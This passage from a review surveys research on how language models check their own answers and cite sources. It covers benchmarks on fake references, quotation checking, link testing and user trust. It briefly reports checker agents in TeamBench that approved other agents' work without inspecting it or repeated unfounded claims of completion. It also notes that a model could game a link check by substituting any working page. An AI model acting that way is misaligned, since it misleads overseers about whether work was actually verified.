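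Jin and colleagues then tried a narrower check. If a second attempt gave a different answer, the model turned the difference into one neutral question about the image. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either answer, and the result decided whether the original stood. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. In total, it overturned 2,809 wrong answers and 1,064 right ones. It can't catch an error that the second attempt repeats, because then there is no difference to ask about.

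#### Using a different model

A model checking another model's work won't favour its own errors, but it can still miss the other model's mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Errors by stronger models were harder to detect, partly because weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips. A checker that does well on a weak model's work may therefore do worse on a strong one's.

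A checker can also inherit an error from the evidence it uses. In one case from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a GPT-5.6 model compared a solution with the solver's own record of its work. The record contained the wrong ranking that had spoiled the solution, and the checker approved the solution with a score of 0.9998. A stronger GPT-5.6 model found the problem. But both models approved a database repair after comparing it with the database the solver itself had repaired, and both rejected a correct video program because it used a module the task hadn't mentioned.

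A model assigned to check another's work sometimes barely checks it. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests AI agents working in teams, examined 384 cases in which one agent had wrongly approved another's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 often approved the work without inspecting the evidence, while Gemini 3 Flash often repeated the other agent's claim that the job was complete.

### Judging whether references exist

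None of these procedures was built for invented references, but two recent benchmarks tested models as judges of them. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, gave twelve models 1,119 references, more than half of them fake, and asked for a verdict without any search. These are five of the results:

| Model | Fake references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
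| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 detected almost the same share of fake references, but DeepSeek also rejected most of the real ones. The test probably overstates how well all the models perform, because nearly all the real references are papers from major machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which appear often in training text. Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training ended.

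Access to databases did not necessarily make a model better at telling real references from fake ones. When GPT-5.1 could look references up, it caught 96.7% of the fakes, but its false-alarm rate rose to 47.8%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

*GhostCite* reports much worse results. Thirteen models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references with web search switched on, and their average accuracy was 38%. Guessing would give 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain that figure. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%, but it flagged 88% of the valid references as well as every invalid one. The two tests used different references, models and prompts, so they can't be compared closely, but in both, some models rejected most of the correct items.

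### From a verdict to a better answer

Even a fairly good check can make answers worse if the model rewrites everything it doubts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS reasoning models, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model checked its own solution, and if it reported an error, it looked for the first wrong step and tried again from there.

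The check flagged 68.3% of wrong solutions and passed 66.9% of correct ones. By the end, the process had made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Taking nine verdicts and rewriting only if all nine found an error reduced these figures to 6.0% and 3.5%.

The main difficulty was knowing which answers were wrong. When the researchers told the models which solutions had failed, the same method raised accuracy by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. When the models weren't told, the researchers restored the original answer if the model reported an error but couldn't locate it, or if it still rejected its answer when its attempts ran out. With this safeguard, the models corrected more answers than they spoiled in nearly every round, and the method improved accuracy more than factored Chain-of-Verification did for seven of the eight models.

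In Cheng and colleagues' tests on an arithmetic puzzle, a faulty draft still influenced most models even when they had correctly judged it to be wrong. This is a reason to hide the draft during both the check and the revision, which Chain-of-Verification does not do.

Agents that carry out computer tasks have an advantage in checking their own work because they can run a program to see whether it works. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten such agents checked their work 99.5% of the time, and that 92.7% of the errors they reported were real. They still missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found.

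### What the checks cost

The number of model calls follows from the design of each procedure. The table assumes an answer with ten claims and one checking question for each:

| Procedure | Calls, including the draft |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 2 |
| Chain-of-Verification, joint | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification, two-step | 4 |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | 13 |
| Chain-of-Verification, factor and revise | 23 |
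| LM vs LM, one examination per claim | about 140 |
| LM vs LM, majority of three | about 420 |

With *n* questions, the factored version needs *n* + 3 calls and the version with explicit comparison needs 2*n* + 3. Long texts need somewhat more, because the model plans its questions one passage at a time. The software can send the questions at the same time, so the wait need not grow as fast as the number of calls.

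The estimate for LM vs LM assumes an average examination with ChatGPT, in which the witness answered seven questions and the examiner needed about seven calls to write them, ask for follow-ups and give a ruling. VeriFY needs only one call, with a longer reply, but the developer has to train the model first. The researchers also tested VeriFY on single questions rather than long answers.

Some of the comparisons are unfair because the baselines that Cohen and colleagues used with ChatGPT needed one or two calls per claim, while cross-examination with a majority vote needed about 42. The experiment therefore can't show whether cross-examination finds more errors than asking the original question 42 times.

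### Design features that matter

The best evidence for a design feature comes from experiments that changed little else. Chain-of-Verification provides such evidence for hiding the draft, asking open questions and explicitly comparing each answer with the draft, though only in one old base model. Samanta's experiment does the same for restoring the original answer when the model cannot locate a supposed error. However, the medical experiment shows that hiding the earlier answer is not enough if the model then has to solve the same problem in the same way.

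Making the check compulsory may matter as much as its quality. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, secretly replaced a calculator's result with a plausible wrong one while two Claude models solved 31 mathematics problems. Without a check, Haiku 4.5 got 72% of the affected problems right and Sonnet 5 got 81%. When a prompt made them reconsider before finishing, both got 100%. When they instead had the option of consulting a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the problem and the disputed result, they got about 80%. They consulted it in only 7 of 54 cases, and their final answer was right in all 7.

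This compulsory check worked even though the models could still see their earlier work, probably because the problems were easy enough for them to recalculate correctly. A checking step also improved models' scores on the Japanese bar examination, perhaps because the models again had the means to find the right answer themselves. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) attributes the improvement to correcting inconsistencies between several legal propositions, not to supplying missing knowledge.

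An invented reference is usually a different kind of error. Davidson and colleagues found three stages as the amount written about a subject increases. With very little, models can neither recall a fact nor recognize it. With more, they can recognize it but not reliably recall it, and with plenty they can do both. Self-verification can help most in the middle stage. Even frontier models mostly did not reach the last stage with old lottery numbers, and the same is probably true of the details of a rarely cited paper. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 much with such facts, and it made the model more likely to accept both true and false statements.

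## Requiring quotations and citations that are checked against a source

A model can't recover a fact it never learned by checking its own answer, but it can get that fact from a document. A quotation is the easiest kind of evidence to check against a document, because a program can search for the exact words without judging what they mean. An explanation is harder to check because it has no fixed words to search for. A program can also look up a reference, but that only shows that the source exists.

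The fake *Varghese* opinion attributed a passage to *El Al v. Tseng* that the real decision doesn't contain, so a text search of that decision would have exposed it. The search has to use a copy that the model did not write, because a quotation from *Varghese* could have matched the text ChatGPT made up for that case.

Unlike a request to a human liar for checkable details, a demand for quotations is useful only if someone actually runs the search.

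### From retrieval to revision

A system that requires quotations can work in five steps:

1. Retrieval: software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt.
2. Quotation: the model copies the passage that supports each claim, or reports that it found none.
3. Text match: a program searches the document for the quoted words.
4. Support check: a person or another model judges whether the passage supports the claim.
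5. Revision or abstention: the system corrects or removes claims that fail, or declines to answer.

One medical error shows which mistakes each step can catch. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found two answers that put the threshold for a type of fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute, when the European guideline gives 170. Their system did not ask for quotations. If it had, and the model had misquoted the guideline as giving 175, the text match would have failed. If the model had quoted the guideline correctly but written 175 in its answer, the match would have passed, and only the support check could have caught the mistake. If the software had retrieved a document that gave 175, the answer could have passed every step.

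| Error | Step that can catch it |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Retrieval |
| The model invented or changed the quoted words | Text match |
| The quotation is real but does not support the claim | Support check |
| The quotation omits a nearby qualification | Support check, if the checker sees the surrounding text |
| The document is wrong, out of date or not the one the user meant | None of them reliably |

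Munin, an assistant that answers questions from a research group's collection of papers, must quote the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that it found nothing. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) found that Munin quoted a real sentence but misread it in about 9% of its positive answers.

They also describe a harder case, in which the model supplies the DOI of a different real paper. The assistant then reads the wrong paper and quotes it accurately, so every check passes. A person would notice a wrong title but not a wrong DOI, so Munin also accepts titles. It treats a DOI as suspicious if neither the user's message nor any earlier search result contains that DOI.

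For each question, Fischer and colleagues removed the paper containing the answer from the collection to test whether Munin would decline to answer. With two Qwen models, Munin declined about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and about eight in ten with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The answers it still gave were not necessarily fabricated, because a model may have learned the fact in training.

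These results are for the whole system, which searches repeatedly and reads papers in full, so they don't isolate the effect of requiring quotations. They do show that giving a model some documents isn't enough, since a simpler setup that retrieved a fixed set of passages and then answered did worse than the same models with no documents.

### GopherCite and "According to" prompting

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind that DeepMind trained to answer questions and quote from pages found through Google Search. After a short period of training on good examples, it quoted word for word about 75% of the time. DeepMind then made misquotation impossible by letting the model choose, once it had started a quotation, only words that continued a passage in the document.

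Human raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was sufficient evidence for it. The best versions met both standards for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. These versions wrote many candidate answers, as many as 64 for each factual question, and a second model trained on raters' preferences chose one. When the system that scored 80% wrote only one answer per question, it met both standards 50% of the time, even though its quotations were exact.

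The second model's score also determined when GopherCite replied "I don't know". When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. For every 100 factual questions, GopherCite would have given 80 good answers and 20 poor ones without the option to decline, and it gave about 63 good answers and 7 poor ones with it. Declining therefore removed roughly 17 good answers along with 13 poor ones.

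GopherCite's answers could be false even when a quotation supported them. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers reasonable and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quotation makes some true answers hard to give. For example, there may be no page to quote that says Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Similarly, it is easy to believe that no US president was ever an AI researcher, but proving it would take a long list of occupations.

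A quotation can also be selective. A model might quote a study's conclusion that several later studies failed to reproduce, and neither a text match nor a check of that one passage would reveal the problem. GopherCite wrote its answer before choosing the quotation, so the answer did not necessarily come from the quoted passage.

Weller and colleagues (2023), in *"According to . . ."*, tried to get some of the benefit without supplying documents by adding phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to their prompts. They measured how much of each answer's wording also appeared in Wikipedia. The overlap rose with these phrases and fell when they asked models to avoid such wording. This shows that prompts can change how much models draw on text they saw in training. But an answer can still combine genuine phrases into a false statement, and the model still works from memory, with all the problems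 that causes for references.

### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of citations. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the tested model has given three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. To limit costs, the researchers scored 500 of the conversations and checked up to five claims per answer.

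For each claim, an automatic judge searches the web and reads the cited source in full where it can. It checks whether the source exists and matches the details given (reference grounding) and whether the source supports the claim (content grounding). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In the paper's example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The model cited the right paper with the right details, so the reference was grounded. But the content was not grounded, because that paper stresses that the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

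Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for packages and functions that do not exist, and counted whole answers instead of claims.

| Share with a hallucination | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
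| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, but nearly all of the improvement was in research and medicine. Its rate for programming rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's rate for law. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

#### Real sources that do not support the claim

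On research questions, search greatly reduced references that did not exist or had wrong details. They fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Subtracting these from the totals gives the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

| Research questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 47% | 46% |

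Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but hardly changed how often it cited a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often could not open PDF files, so they found papers they couldn't read. They also note that Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages, whereas GPT cited more research papers.

These rates don't measure how many claims a model made up, because a single wrong page number fails the reference test and partial support fails the content test. They also depend on an imperfect automatic judge, which agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on 97% of references but only 88% of content in a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers.

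#### Later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, as in the experiments on snowballing. In support, they report that 4% to 20%, depending on the model, of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later.

This probably explains only part of the rise, since most incorrect references were not repeated. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because the model playing the user had instructions to be specific. The rates fell in programming, where follow-ups tended to narrow the task. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same follow-up questions in fresh conversations.

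#### No comparison without the demand

HalluHard can't show whether asking for citations caused any of the errors, because every question included that request. It also can't show whether requiring quotations would have helped. The paper describes a requirement to quote sources word for word, but the prompt it prints for legal questions requires only citations.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a comparison. The researchers asked models 350 short factual questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models abstained much more often than they did in the long answers with citations, and they were more likely to abstain on invented items than on real ones.

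By contrast, the older open models in Naboulsi's study fabricated most about works that did not exist. Newer models may be better at detecting unfamiliar titles. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real work leaves just enough trace in the training text to prompt a model to guess.

### Correcting answers against a document

Masimov and colleagues tested a system that writes an answer from memory and then checks it against retrieved passages. They gave it 160 cardiology questions, 100 of them about individual patients. GPT-5.4 was told to be specific and not to hedge, and it answered each question in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each one with five passages from European guidelines. If the passages contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, and the process could repeat up to three times. The researchers tried four ways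 of retrieving passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers.

The checker flagged 606 claims in the first drafts. The researchers audited all of them, and an experienced doctor confirmed the errors:

| What the audit found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| Agreed with the guideline | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

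Fewer than half of the flags were therefore real errors. Counting every flag as an error would have roughly doubled the reported number of errors.

The checker still flagged 49 genuine errors across 32 of the final answers. Masimov and colleagues call this a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 claims at the start with 32 answers at the end. If we count claims both times, the number falls from 284 to 49, or by about 83%.

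That figure also leaves out errors the checker missed. The doctor reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found 5 wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with an uncertainty range of 95 to 963. The best estimate is that the checker missed more errors than it caught, so the reported share of answers with a genuine error, 1.7%, is almost certainly too low.

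Most of the errors were not invented evidence, so the study is more informative about correcting half-remembered facts than about catching fake sources. Of 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a dose or a cut-off, 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain.

#### When correction adds errors

Of the 49 errors that remained, 17 came from the correction process. If the checker wrongly flags a true claim, GPT-5.4 has to change it, and may write something false or weaken the claim until the checker no longer flags it.

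Running the check several times catches more errors. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. More runs also produce more false alarms, but asking a second model to confirm each flag reduces them. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged claims, it agreed with 234 of the 284 genuine flags and 149 of the other 322. If the system had changed a claim only when both models objected, 61% of the claims it changed would have been genuine errors instead of 47%, but it would have left 50 known errors uncorrected.

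A human reviewer could also use disagreement between the models to decide which claims to check. Among the accepted claims the doctor reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

Corrections to references can do less damage, because a publisher's record is less open to interpretation than a guideline. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and author names of 931 papers and asked for complete reference entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones. The researchers then had a program fetch an authoritative record for each paper and asked the model to revise its entry, which raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%.

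The order of work also mattered here. Revision made things worse in 0.8% of cases when models finished their search and draft before seeing the record, and in 4.8% when they did everything in one step. A system could avoid even the smaller risk by inserting the publisher's record directly, much as GopherCite's software copied quotations from the page.

### Checking links and theorems

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, may cite dozens of web pages in one answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links from ten commercial systems. It counted 3% to 13% of links as invented, meaning that the page would not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these links may have led to real pages that disappeared.

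The two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's invented only 3.5%, less than most of the models with ordinary search, so long reports evidently don't have to contain many fake links.

The researchers then gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their own answers. This table shows the share of links that did not load:

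| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

A link-checking tool works only if the model acts on its results. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links from the three larger models, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment.

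A working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. If a check only tests whether links work, a model can pass it by replacing a dead link with any page that loads. That would turn a failure of reference grounding into a failure of content grounding, where the source exists but doesn't support the claim. HalluHard suggests that content-grounding failures are already more common, and they take longer to spot.

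Mathematicians need an even stricter check, because a proof can fail if it relies on a slightly misstated theorem. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems. The paper reports that without a separate citation checker, a high percentage of the citations from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were wrong, but it gives no exact figure. The models invented theorems, credited theorems to the wrong source, or cited papers that did not contain the theorem cited.

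QED therefore requires the model to write out each theorem it uses, say where it appears and show that its conditions hold. A separate checker then tests whether

- the link works,
- the title and authors match,
- the statement appears in the stated place,
- the wording matches the source exactly, and
- the proof satisfies all of the theorem's conditions.

The last test addresses the problem that a real, correctly quoted theorem may still not apply to the case at hand.

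The evidence for these rules comes from two problems on which An and colleagues removed parts of the system. Without the required format, the model misstated a theorem in some attempts and then applied it wrongly. Without the citation checker, one proof depended on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished notes.

One version of the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians later agreed with all 17 acceptances. This is encouraging, but a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. We also can't tell from this result how much the citation checks contributed, because the verifier tested every step of the argument too.

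### Whether people check the sources

The person reading the answer is often the final checker. Kim and colleagues followed their small study of ChatGPT users with an experiment on 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

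| Participants who gave the same answer as Theta | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, which is what a useful form of evidence should do. But when Theta was wrong, an explanation alongside the sources cancelled most of the benefit. (The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than its right ones when they saw only the answer.)

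The best format for accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right a share *q* of the time, and people respond as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is

- 73.4*q* + 31.8(1 − *q*) percent with sources only, and
- 79.9*q* + 23.1(1 − *q*) percent with sources and an explanation.

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.57. Above that, people do better overall with both, even though they accept more of the wrong answers. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the figures are about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. A user who mainly wants to avoid the occasional serious error might still prefer sources alone.

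Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link in the four tasks that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer instead of Theta's 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may be partly because more careful people click more. Sources also raised people's average confidence in their final answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

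The participants could not ask Theta for sources, so evidence on how often people ask for them comes from the earlier study of 16 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT gave them sources in 17 of 48 tasks at first, and in 30 of 47 after the researchers suggested prompts such as "Provide sources for the answer".

The larger experiment suggests one reason people don't ask for evidence: an explanation may satisfy them, even when the answer is wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no support, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

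All the sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the results may not apply to fake links or to real papers that don't support the claim. The experiment also used links, which few participants opened. More of them might well read a quotation beside the answer, and Menick and colleagues chose quotations for GopherCite partly to save readers the effort of opening a source. A quotation could also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the explanations did.
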